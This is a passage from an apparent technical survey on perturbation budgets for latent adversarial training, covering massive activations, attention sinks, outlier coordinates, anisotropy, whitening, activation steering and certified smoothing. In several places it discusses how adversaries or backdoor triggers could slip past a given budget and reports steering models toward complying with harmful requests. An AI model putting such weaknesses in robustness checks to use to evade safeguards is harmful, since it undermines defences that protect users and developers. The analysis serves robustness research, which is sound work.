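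*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

A fairly modest input can trigger the amplification. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the MLP block's input at different tokens in Llama-3.2-1B. At the first token of one random sequence, coordinate 894 was about 8.8 and every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. At the other tokens, coordinate 894 was around 1 or less. They then fed the block random vectors and found that the output contained massive activations when they swapped the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

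Under their theorem, as one input coordinate v grows, the output approaches v² times a fixed vector, a weighted sum of columns of W_down. In Llama-3.2-1B, one column has 99.98% of the squared weight, and that column has the shape of a massive activation. Mao and colleagues dispute the earlier account's assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. Of the six models they examined, only LLaMA-2-7B came close to meeting it.

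An adversary may therefore be able to create a massive activation without a massive perturbation. Llama-3.2-1B's activations have 2,048 coordinates, so with gains of 1 their length after normalization is about 45, and a value of 8.8 is about a fifth of that. An attack at the embedding comes before the amplifying MLP block. If it pushed the right coordinate far enough at an ordinary token, the model could turn the small perturbation into a very large one a layer or two later.

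### From massive activations to attention sinks

An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each visible token. The softmax function converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Even when no token is relevant, the weights must still add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight anyway. Tokens that receive this surplus weight are called attention sinks. The sink is usually the first token because it is visible to every later token.

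Massive activations help a token serve as an attention sink. After RMSNorm, nearly all of the token's vector lies in its few massive coordinates. The ratios between these coordinates are almost fixed, so the vector and the key computed from it are nearly the same in every prompt. Heads can learn queries that match this key. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, found that the sink's value vector is comparatively small. A head can therefore reduce its output to the residual stream by putting most of its attention weight on the sink.

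Mao and colleagues tested the connection by overwriting coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences. Before the change, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. When they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the token's share of attention fell, but only to about 46%. When they set it to zero, the share stayed near 89%. A high value in coordinate 894 therefore can't be the only thing that makes the first token a sink.

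Sinks also affect how far a perturbation spreads. In the bound that He and colleagues proved, a perturbation at an earlier token counts in proportion to the attention weight on that token, so a perturbation at a sink enters the attention output of nearly every later token with a large weight. Normalization offsets this under an absolute budget, because it divides the perturbation by the sink's enormous norm. Under a relative budget, the permitted perturbation grows with that norm, so normalization no longer offsets the large attention weight.

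### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in the layer where they first appeared and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Lower perplexity is better.

| Replacement | LLaMA-2-7B perplexity | LLaMA-2-7B accuracy | LLaMA-2-13B perplexity | LLaMA-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
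| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for Wikipedia text, and the accuracies are averages over five question-answering and reasoning tests. Setting four massive activations to zero destroyed LLaMA-2-7B's ability to predict text, while zeroing four values of ordinary size made no difference. The model evidently depends on the massive activations being present, but not on how they vary from text to text.

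That variation is still large in absolute terms. The largest massive activation in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so harmless differences between texts can move this coordinate by more than 20 times the radius of 6 used in two of the LAT studies. Setting the activation to zero takes a perturbation of about 2,557, which exceeds both a radius of 6 and a 10% relative budget.

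The distances h(x′) − h(x) between normal and failing runs need care for the same reason. Suppose a jailbreak adds a sentence at the start of a prompt to LLaMA-2-7B. The first full stop is now the one in the added sentence, so the full stop that used to carry massive activations should lose them. Its activation would move by at least several hundred, for a reason unrelated to the jailbreak's success. If the added text comes after the first token, the first token's activation cannot change, because it cannot attend to later tokens.

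The damage from zeroing extreme values also depends on where they are zeroed. Raman and colleagues zeroed them inside the MLP block, just before multiplication by W_down. In Llama-3.2-3B, this reduced the block's largest output from 328 to 24 but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 5.6 to 6.2. When they instead zeroed the massive values in the block's output, perplexity rose above one million. The remaining value of 24 may explain the difference, since it would still be one of the largest in the token's activation, and normalization would magnify it once the massive values were gone. GPT-2 was an exception, hardly damaged by either intervention.

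### A relative budget when one coordinate dominates

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the others near 1 in magnitude. Its length is about 1,002, so a 10% relative budget allows a perturbation of length about 100, which is more than the combined length of the 4,095 ordinary coordinates, about 64.

This budget would barely change the large coordinate, but an adversary can apply all of it to the ordinary ones. Erasing them takes a perturbation of norm 64, and replacing them with an orthogonal pattern of the same length takes about 91. The adversary can therefore replace everything the activation represents outside the large coordinate while turning the activation as a whole by less than 6°.

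The gains in the next RMSNorm determine whether the small angle or the complete replacement is the better description. If all gains were 1, the block's input would have length 64, with almost all of it from the large coordinate and a combined length of about 4 from the ordinary ones. But Qiu and colleagues found very small gains in outlier dimensions. In one of their models, the gain for coordinate 304 fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1. That gain would shrink the large coordinate's contribution from 64 to about 0.3. The block's input would then consist mostly of the ordinary coordinates, and the perturbation of length 91 would turn it by almost 90°.

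Relative budgets adjust for differences in norm between layers and tokens, but here they overcorrect because the large coordinate inflates the norm. An absolute ε of 6 allows a perturbation of about 9% of the ordinary coordinates' norm of 64, whether the large coordinate is 1,000 or 1. A developer could get a similar result with a relative budget by excluding the outlier coordinates from the norm, so that a 10% budget would be 6.4.

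The error is worse for an outlier dimension than for a massive activation of the same size, because an outlier dimension can inflate the budget throughout the prompt, while a massive activation does so at only a few tokens.

### Standard deviations and clipping ranges

Some LAT experiments rescale the budget to the activations' natural variation. The simplest way is to measure each coordinate in units of its own standard deviation, but a single massive activation can greatly inflate that standard deviation. Suppose a coordinate equals 2,557 at one token and stays near zero at all others, where its standard deviation is 0.5. Its overall standard deviation is 40 over a 4,096-token text and 254 over a 100-token prompt, the latter about 500 times the variation at ordinary tokens.

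A budget of one standard deviation would then let the adversary add 254 to this coordinate at every token, far more than it naturally varies at most tokens. RMSNorm would also shrink all the other coordinates as a result, which could leave this one dominating the activation.

Clipping to the batch's range, as Casper and colleagues do, has a similar weakness. If a developer computes the range separately for each coordinate across all tokens, one massive activation at a first token means that clipping allows the same value in that coordinate at every other token. If one range covers all 4,096 coordinates, a single value of 2,557 raises the upper limit for every coordinate, and clipping does almost nothing. The norm limit still applies in both cases, but clipping no longer keeps the perturbed activations near normal values.

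Excluding the tokens that carry massive activations from the statistics would avoid most of this distortion, though outlier dimensions would remain at the other tokens. Massive activations also distort measures of how coordinates vary together. Li and Subramani found that very few directions account for 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, and that this coincides with the extreme values.

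### The L-infinity budget depends on the axes

An L-infinity budget limits how much of a perturbation the adversary can concentrate in one coordinate, but it still allows perturbations with a large L2 length. The corners of the cube it defines have an L2 length of ε√d, or 64ε in 4,096 dimensions, and a point chosen at random inside the cube typically has an L2 length of about 37ε.

The same ε also has very different effects on different coordinates. In the LLaMA-2-7B example, a change of 0.5 alters the largest value by 0.02% but is two and a half times the median value. If ε were large enough to change the massive activation meaningfully, the adversary could overwrite nearly every other coordinate. The gains also change the effect of ε. Raman and colleagues found that in the first layer of LLaMA-13B, the gains create outlier coordinates that are not in the stream itself. A change of ε in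 one of these coordinates can be much larger than an equal change elsewhere by the time it reaches the block.

The architecture gives no obvious reason to measure a perturbation along these particular axes, because every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices that can mix all the coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes how to rotate the stream without changing what the model computes, by multiplying every matrix that reads from the stream by a rotation and every matrix that writes to it by the inverse. This is exact if normalization uses a single gain for all coordinates.

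The rotated model gives the same answers to every prompt, and an L2 ball around an activation contains equivalent perturbations in both models. However, a perturbation at a corner of the original model's L-infinity cube may lie far outside the rotated model's cube, so two models with identical behaviour can pass different L-infinity tests.

In practice, training gives the axes a special role. Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with more extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of a typical activation should have a kurtosis of about 3. In their 200-million-parameter model, it was far higher. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, whose values sometimes exceeded 6. After a random rotation of the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

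They then tested possible causes of the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike did not remove them. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against limited numerical precision as the cause. They also trained models that rotated the stream at every read and write. These models learned equally well, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The researchers concluded that transformers don't need preferred axes, and tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

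These measurements only weakly support an L-infinity budget. Some axes hold extreme values, and a single shared ε works worst on those axes. The measurements also don't show that each remaining coordinate has a separate meaning, as a pixel does.

A rotation shows how a coordinate-wise limit depends on the choice of axes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) considers a vector with one huge coordinate and chooses a rotation that spreads it evenly across all the coordinates. Applied to the activation above, this turns the 1,000 into about 16 in each of 4,096 coordinates. With the ordinary content added, the largest value would be around 19. Suppose a developer sets ε at 10% of the largest coordinate. Before the rotation, ε is 100 and a perturbation at a corner of the cube has a length of 6,400, more than six times that of the activation. After the rotation, ε is 1.9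 and the perturbation at a corner has a length of about 120.

### Quantization error

Quantization produces real perturbations with a limit on each coordinate. It stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, to save memory and computation. The simplest method, absmax, divides the range from zero to the largest absolute value into 127 steps and rounds every number to the nearest step. This changes each coordinate by at most half a step, so the rounding error lies inside an L-infinity cube.

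For the activation with one coordinate at 1,000, the rounding step is 7.9 and the error limit is 3.9 per coordinate. All the coordinates near 1 round to zero, leaving only the large one. The error still lies well inside a 10% relative ball, because its L2 length is 64, or 6.4% of the activation's length. Rotating the activation first, as above, reduces the step to about 0.15, so the error is at most 0.08 per coordinate and about 5 in L2 length.

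Kaul and colleagues trained two 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 models, one in the usual way and one with two changes that remove nearly all extreme activations. Quantizing to 8 bits with a single scale per tensor raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 13.4 to 45.1, but the modified model's only from 13.3 to 13.5. With a separate scale for each channel, the ordinary model's perplexity rose by just 0.2.

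The last result favours giving coordinates separate limits rather than one shared ε, but it doesn't establish which limits to use against an adversary. Rounding errors aren't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses, so a model that tolerates them may still fail under an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

### Artifact or function?

Researchers disagree about whether models need their extreme activations or have them only because of common design choices. The dispute dates to at least 2024, when Sun, Chen and colleagues called massive activations indispensable and Kaul and colleagues treated extreme values as a removable by-product of the training algorithm. Papers from 2025 and 2026 added evidence on both sides. The answer affects whether a perturbation budget will always have to allow for such values.

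Several findings suggest that extreme activations are an artifact of optimization. Kaul and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with different optimizers. The largest activation averaged 432 across layers with Adam and 18 with plain gradient descent with momentum, though the second model needed eight times as much training. They then designed OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's updates in rotated coordinates and reduced the average to 44 with almost no loss in performance. *S2D* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that the main directions carry meaning but their extreme magnitudes are mostly a by-product of optimization.

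The two kinds of extreme value respond to different changes. Kaul and colleagues also tried softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax so that a head can give every token a low weight. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, softmax-1 cut the average peak at the first token from 7,018 to 1,134, but the peak at other tokens only from 1,015 to 968. OrthoAdam alone reduced the peak at other tokens to 433 and the peak at the first token to 4,285.

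Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute massive activations and attention sinks mostly to the architecture. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalization on each block's output greatly reduced massive activations but left attention sinks in place. Adding a gate that adjusts each attention head's output based on the current text removed most of both. They conclude that the two usually occur together because normalizing only each block's input lets large values build up, and that language modelling requires neither.

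Qiu and colleagues argue that the extreme values serve to rescale the other coordinates, because under RMSNorm, raising one coordinate makes all the others smaller. In the example above, doubling the large coordinate from 1,000 to 2,000 would halve the values the next block receives from the others. The tiny gains fit this explanation because they shrink the large coordinate itself after it has rescaled the others. Capping activations at 1,000 during training raised the final loss slightly, and with a cap of 100 training failed.

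Results with Dynamic Tanh, which replaces normalization and treats each coordinate separately, seem to conflict. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no loss in performance, but Qiu and colleagues found a large one. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but their Dynamic Tanh model was unstable at that rate, so they had to train it at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a standard rate of 0.0003.

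Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested another version of the artifact explanation, in which extreme values arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. Vemula split the stream into a scratch stream, which blocks could overwrite, and a protected stream, from which the model read its output. In models with up to 290 million parameters, the protected stream developed its own outlier at the first token, smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated at that token. Pressuring the model to write to the protected stream less often concentrated the outlier further.

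This is evidence that separating the two roles isn't enough to prevent outliers. It is weaker evidence about the explanation from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, because the protected stream still adds up contributions without normalizing the total. In Vemula's comparison, normalizing the queries and keys also shrank the outlier in a standard model by about three quarters at nearly the same perplexity.

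| Change | Study | Largest activation | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize each block's output as well as its input | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 3,818 → 520 | perplexity 10.1 → 9.8 |
| Replace normalization with Dynamic Tanh | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 3,818 → 153 | perplexity 10.1 → 10.0 |
| Gate each attention head | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 3,818 → 186 | perplexity 10.1 → 10.1 |
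| Gate the attention output | Qiu and colleagues | 6,000 → 2,800 | loss 1.964 → 1.957 |
| Also gate the output of RMSNorm | Qiu and colleagues | 2,800 → 430 | loss 1.957 → 1.951 |
| Cap activations at 1,000 | Qiu and colleagues | 6,000 → 1,000 | loss 1.964 → 1.970 |
| Replace Adam with OrthoAdam | Kaul and colleagues | 432 → 44 | perplexity 26.6 → 26.8 |

The numbers are comparable only within a study, but the studies disagree less than their labels suggest. Experiments that set massive activations to zero show that a trained model that has them depends on them. A model doesn't need most of them if it has another way to reduce a head's output or rescale an activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found this in GPT-2, where giving each head an extra learned key and value to use as a sink made massive activations disappear.

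The radius of a norm budget can't be reused from one model to another, even when both come from the same developer. Ten percent of the largest activation is more than 100 in Qwen3-235B-A22B and less than 4 in Qwen3-Next.

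## Unequal variance across directions and rescaled budgets

Even apart from a few extreme coordinates, activations vary much more along some directions than along others. An L2 ball has the same radius in every direction, so a budget that is small compared with the natural variation in one direction can be very large compared with the variation in another. Two LAT studies stretched the ball to fit the activations, but this made less difference than one would expect from the geometry.

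### Two meanings of anisotropy

Researchers call the uneven spread of activations anisotropy, a word that covers two separate properties. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) mentions both that activations crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity, and that they concentrate along a few dominant directions.

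The cone comes from an offset that all activations share. We can write each activation as h = μ + r, where μ is the average over many tokens and r is the part that changes from token to token. If μ is long compared with r, all activations point roughly the same way. Unequal variance across directions depends only on r, so a round cloud of activations still forms a narrow cone if it is far from the origin, and a cigar-shaped cloud centred on the origin has an average cosine similarity of about zero.

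The offset cancels in the difference h(x′) − h(x), so it doesn't affect whether an absolute L2 ball contains a given failure, but it does inflate a budget set relative to the activation's length. If activation lengths vary little, the mean cosine similarity between unrelated tokens is roughly the offset's share of the squared length. At a mean of 0.885, the part that varies between tokens has √0.115, or 34%, of the activation's length, so a relative budget of 10% is 29% of that part's length.

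The value of 0.885 comes from the final layer of the smallest GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens in four models from 2018 and 2019, each with 768 coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average. In GPT-2's final layer, three coordinates contributed 97%. In layer 11 of XLNet, where the mean was 0.981, a single coordinate contributed 99.6%. The cone therefore lies along a few axes, those of the outlier dimensions, and isn't a property of the space as a whole.

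A coordinate that is large but constant raises every cosine similarity without affecting which pairs of tokens are most alike. To test whether the dominant coordinates also varied, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and checked how well similarities computed from the remaining coordinates predicted the original ones. The remaining coordinates explained only 5% of the variation between pairs after one was removed from layer 11 of BERT, and 23% after three were removed from GPT-2's final layer. The dominant coordinates therefore had a large variance as well as a large mean.

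However, when the researchers set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities, the coordinates that dominated similarity did not have the largest effect. High variance is therefore a poor guide to importance, which is a problem for any budget that allows an adversary the largest perturbations where activations vary most.

### How many directions carry the variance

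One way to summarize the spread around the mean is to find the directions of greatest variance, called principal components, and count how many matter. With λᵢ for the variance along the i-th component, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

It equals the number of coordinates when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 when all the variance lies along a single direction (*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, 2026).

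Li and Subramani used a simpler measure, the number of principal components needed to account for a given share of the variance. The table gives their counts for 50% and 90%.

| Model | Coordinates | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 / 1,722 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 / 1,772 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 / 1,129 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
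| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 835 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 113 / 838 | 1 / 1 | 118 / 914 |

In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 240 of 4,096 directions account for half of the variance. If variance were equal in every direction, it would take 2,048. The typical standard deviation along those 240 directions is about 6.5 times that along the 2,045 directions with the least variance. In the final layer, the typical standard deviation along the top 35 directions is about 21 times that along the bottom 2,977. A fixed L2 budget therefore covers far more of the natural variation in some directions than in others, even in a model whose measured activations contain no massive values.

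The counts of 1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 XL probably reflect a few extreme activations and reveal little about the rest of the space.

Whether a budget should follow this spread depends partly on whether the spread helps the model. Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect because it distorts measures of similarity. Bernas and colleagues review later evidence that it may help models generalize and may be inherent to attention. In their experiments, directions derived from activations captured a larger share of the training gradient than the same number of control directions did. This suggests that training acts mostly along directions the model already uses, which is one reason to measure perturbations against natural variation. This result is compatible with the finding about dominant coordinates, because a set of directions can matter as a whole even if its highest-variance members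 have little influence.

### Covariance, whitening and the Mahalanobis norm

The covariance matrix Σ describes the whole spread at once. It is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over a set of reference activations. Its eigenvectors uᵢ are the principal components, and its eigenvalues λᵢ are the variances along them. The Mahalanobis norm measures a perturbation in units of this variation:

‖δ‖_Σ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = √( Σᵢ (uᵢᵀδ)² / λᵢ )

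where the sum on the right runs over the principal components. Each term is the number of standard deviations that δ moves the activation along one component, squared.

Whitening is a change of coordinates that turns this norm into ordinary length. With U for the matrix of eigenvectors and Λ for the diagonal matrix of variances, the whitened activation is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (h − μ)

Every coordinate of z has a standard deviation of 1, and no two are correlated. An adversary can search within a ball of radius ε in whitened coordinates and convert the result v back with δ = UΛ^(1/2)v. In the original space, the ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends ε√λᵢ along component i.

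Suppose activations vary in only two directions, a wide one with a standard deviation of 10 and a narrow one with a standard deviation of 0.1. An L2 budget of 1 allows any perturbation within a disc that extends a tenth of a standard deviation along the wide direction and ten standard deviations along the narrow one. A Mahalanobis budget of 1 allows any perturbation within an ellipse that extends one standard deviation along each, a distance of 10 along the wide direction and 0.1 along the narrow one. The disc and the ellipse have the same area but share only about 13% of it. Most perturbations in the disc move the activation far outside its usual range in the narrow direction, while the ellipse consists mostly of moves along the wide direction that are too large for the L2 budget.

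A Mahalanobis budget that is small compared with the typical distance between activations can still allow large changes. An activation with 4,096 coordinates is typically about √4096 = 64 from the mean in whitened units, since each coordinate contributes an average of 1 to the squared distance, and two unrelated activations are typically about 90 apart. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, a budget of 22 would be enough to replace an activation's components along the top 240 directions, which hold half of the variance, with those of an unrelated token. An adversary could also use the whole budget on one direction and move 22 standard deviations along it, so whitening does not by itself keep perturbed states realistic.

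### Scaling each coordinate separately

Measuring each coordinate of δ in units of its own standard deviation gives the Mahalanobis norm if the coordinates are uncorrelated, but it may not reflect the shape of the cloud at all if they are correlated. Suppose the two-direction example is rotated by 45°, so that both coordinates rise together along the wide direction and one rises as the other falls along the narrow direction. Both coordinates then have a standard deviation of 7.07, so dividing by it leaves the ball round, and a budget of 1 allows a move of 7.07 in any direction. Along the narrow direction, that is 71 standard deviations. Like an L-infinity budget, per-coordinate scaling also depends on the choice of axes, whereas the Mahalanobis norm does not.

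Full whitening needs much more data than scaling by coordinate, which uses only 4,096 variances. The full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from n activations has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 independent directions. A batch of 16 prompts with 100 tokens each would therefore leave about 2,500 of the 4,096 directions with an estimated variance of zero. Σ would then have no inverse, and the ellipsoid would have zero width in those directions.

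### Reference data and the floor on small variances

"Natural variation" means variation within whatever data the developer used to estimate Σ. Suppose harmless and harmful prompts each have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and their averages are 6 apart. If the developer estimates Σ from harmless prompts alone, moving from one average to the other takes a budget of 6. If the developer pools equal numbers of both, the gap between the averages adds to the variance. The standard deviation rises to √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2, and the same move takes a budget of only 1.9. Pooling makes it easier for the adversary to move along the direction that separates the groups.

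The same effect is a disadvantage when the developer doesn't know what the failure is. Suppose a backdoor trigger moves an activation by 5 along the narrow direction of the earlier example, and the reference data contain no triggers. An L2 budget of 5 would include this state, but a Mahalanobis budget would have to be 50 to include it. If a failure moved the activation by 5 along the wide direction instead, a Mahalanobis budget of 0.5 would be enough. Whitening therefore favours failures that exaggerate ordinary variation and excludes failures along directions that vary little in the reference data. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to those data.

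A floor on small variances limits this problem and prevents division by zero. If the developer treats every standard deviation below 1 as 1, the backdoor in the example needs a budget of 5 again. Some methods instead keep only the leading principal components, which has the opposite effect because the adversary can't move along the discarded directions at all. The choice of floor or cut-off matters as much as ε because it can determine whether the permitted set contains a given failure.

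### Two tests in latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues tested per-coordinate scaling. They constrained δ to the usual ball, multiplied each coordinate by its standard deviation within the batch, and added the product to the activation. They also set a floor α so that every coordinate could move at least a little. Taken literally, their formula applies the floor to the scaled perturbation, which would rule out every negative shift, so they probably meant to apply it to the standard deviations.

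They compared standard and scaled budgets on all three of their tasks: classifying images, classifying text and generating text. For each task, they looked at the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness to new attacks or implanted backdoors. They found no clear difference between the two kinds of budget and pooled runs from both in their main results.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whitening by principal components while training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. The base method, Who's Harry Potter (WHP), trains the model on a rewritten version of the books with generic names and details. A contrastive variant, WHP-C, also trains it to predict the original text badly, and WHP-C-LAT adds an adversary that perturbs activations to bring the original text back. Their reference data for whitening were activations on the original text and on the generic rewrites.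 They hoped this would make the adversary work with coherent features related to the books.

They also changed the training method in the whitened experiment, where they trained low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the model's weights, with a rank of 64. The table compares these results with those of their main experiment. The four columns after MMLU show how much knowledge of the books remained when the researchers asked in Spanish, used a jailbreak prompt, or put a plot summary or an excerpt in the prompt, so lower is better.

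| Experiment | Method | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | WHP | 46.3% | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Main | WHP-C | 45.6% | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Main | WHP-C-LAT | 43.9% | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Whitened, with adapters | WHP | 43.7% | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Whitened, with adapters | WHP-C | 43.2% | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
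| Whitened, with adapters | WHP-C-LAT | 44.0% | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

In the main experiment, adding LAT to WHP-C reduced the remaining knowledge by an average of 55% across the four tests and lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. In the whitened experiment, adding LAT reduced the remaining knowledge by 10% and raised the MMLU score by 0.8 points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that whitening weakened the unlearning but improved the trade-off with general ability.

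The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. The LAT models had almost the same MMLU score in both experiments, 43.9% and 44.0%. The comparison changed because the baselines, WHP and WHP-C, both scored about 2.5 points lower in the whitened experiment. Neither method perturbs activations, so whitening can't have caused the drop. The adapters are the most likely cause, and they may also have weakened the unlearning.

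### Why rescaling made so little difference

The comparison by Casper and colleagues may have hidden an effect of rescaling. Their sweep over ε removes any difference in overall size between the two balls and leaves only the difference in shape. Their clipping also partly tied the standard budget to natural variation. Finally, per-coordinate scaling ignores correlations between coordinates, which may account for much of the unequal variance across directions.

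Another possible reason is that only a few directions matter for the output. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) estimates that in Llama-3.1-8B, only about seven of 4,096 independent perturbation directions at the first layer survive to the last layer. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) finds that perturbations along prediction-relevant directions do orders of magnitude more harm than others at almost every layer. If an adversary relies on a handful of such directions, and activations have a similar standard deviation s along each of them, a Mahalanobis budget of ε reaches about as far along them as an L2 budget of sε. Sweeping over ε would then yield roughly equivalent settings for both.

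A search that stops before the edge of the ball is a less convincing explanation, because whitening also changes the search. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, a gradient step in whitened coordinates moves the activation in proportion to Σg instead of g. In the two-direction example, with equal gradients along both directions, the whitened search moves 10,000 times as far along the wide direction as along the narrow one, or 100 times as far with sign steps. The whitened and unwhitened searches would therefore probably find different perturbations even if neither reached the edge of its ball.

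The weaker unlearning under whitening fits the finding that high-variance coordinates need not have much influence on the output. An adversary that moves mostly along high-variance directions may use its budget on changes that have little effect on the output, and training against a weak adversary changes the model less. But a radius that was too small would produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to use the same training method in both cases and choose the two radii so that both adversaries raise the loss equally before training begins.

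### Covariance as a limit on steering

Research on activation steering also provides evidence about rescaled limits, because a steering vector is a perturbation of the residual stream. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) use the Mahalanobis distance to decide how strongly to steer. They collect activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour, reduce them to their leading principal components, and find the distance from the mean within which 95% of them fall. They then add as much of the steering vector as they can while keeping the activation within that distance. If no amount brings the activation within it, they use the amount that brings it closest.

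This rule limits where the activation ends up, whereas a LAT budget limits how far it moves. The reduction to a few components matters because the rule would otherwise allow large movements. If activations had a Gaussian distribution in all 4,096 dimensions, a typical one would be 64 standard deviations from the mean, and the 95% limit would be about 65.2. By Pythagoras, a typical activation could then move about 12 standard deviations perpendicular to its offset from the mean before crossing the limit.

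On seven classification and multiple-choice datasets, this method had a higher average steering score than its two competitors in five of six models. The method also adapts the steering strength to each token and selects which layers to steer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Mahalanobis limit contributed.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses activation covariance, but weights directions the opposite way. Its method, COAST, minimizes δᵀMδ while requiring the steered activation to have a chosen cosine similarity with the target direction. M is the average of hhᵀ over reference text. Because M is not inverted, the objective penalizes changes along high-variance directions most. The mean activation μ is not subtracted, so M equals Σ + μμᵀ and the objective also penalizes movement along μ.

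In the two-direction example with a mean of zero, a move of 1 along the wide direction has a penalty of 100 under COAST and 0.01 under the squared Mahalanobis norm. Along the narrow direction, the values are reversed. The measures conflict because the Mahalanobis norm is large when the new state would be unusual, while COAST's penalty is large when the move would disturb many other features, assuming that the model's features lie mostly where activations vary. A perturbation can easily be both natural and disruptive, as when it replaces one ordinary prompt's content with another's. For LAT, this means that a large move along a wide direction may change the question being asked, in which case the training target is no longer the right answer.

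COAST barely improved on Slerp, a simpler method that weights all directions equally. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models toward complying with harmful requests and averaged the results over a range of steering strengths. The success rate rose from 52.7% with Slerp to 54.8% with COAST in Llama-3.2-3B, rose by less than half a point in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and fell from 7.6% to 6.9% in Qwen2.5-14B. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks differed between the two methods by no more than about 0.3 points in any model. Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their cost measure and task accuracy, but they obtained the data points by varying the steering strength, so almost any measure of a perturbation's size would rise as accuracy fell.

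In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) got larger effects by comparing the covariances of different groups of activations. They measure the spread of the target concept's examples around a common centre, subtract a multiple of the average spread of the other concepts' examples, and keep the directions where the difference is largest. Projecting the steering vector onto these directions removes variation that the concepts share, such as topic or style.

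To test this, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The ordinary steering vector, the difference between the target's average and the overall average, then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector had a similarity of 0.07 and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 achieved by explicitly deleting the topic direction. A LAT budget could use the same contrast to allow larger perturbations along directions where harmful examples vary and harmless ones don't. But this requires labelled examples of the failure, so it could help with known kinds of jailbreak but not with unsuspected backdoors.

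### Certified ellipsoids

LAT trains against only the perturbations its search finds, whereas a certificate guarantees that no perturbation within some region changes the answer. Randomized smoothing produces such guarantees by adding random noise to many copies of an input and taking the most common answer. The larger the majority, the further the input can move before another answer could win. If the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the certified region is an L2 ball.

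In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) shape the noise to the data instead. For each input, they find its 500 nearest neighbours, compute the neighbours' covariance and draw noise whose covariance is a scaled copy of it. In whitened coordinates this noise has equal variance in every direction, so the standard proof applies, and the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid in the original space. The radius in whitened units is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise scale, p is a lower bound on the majority's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

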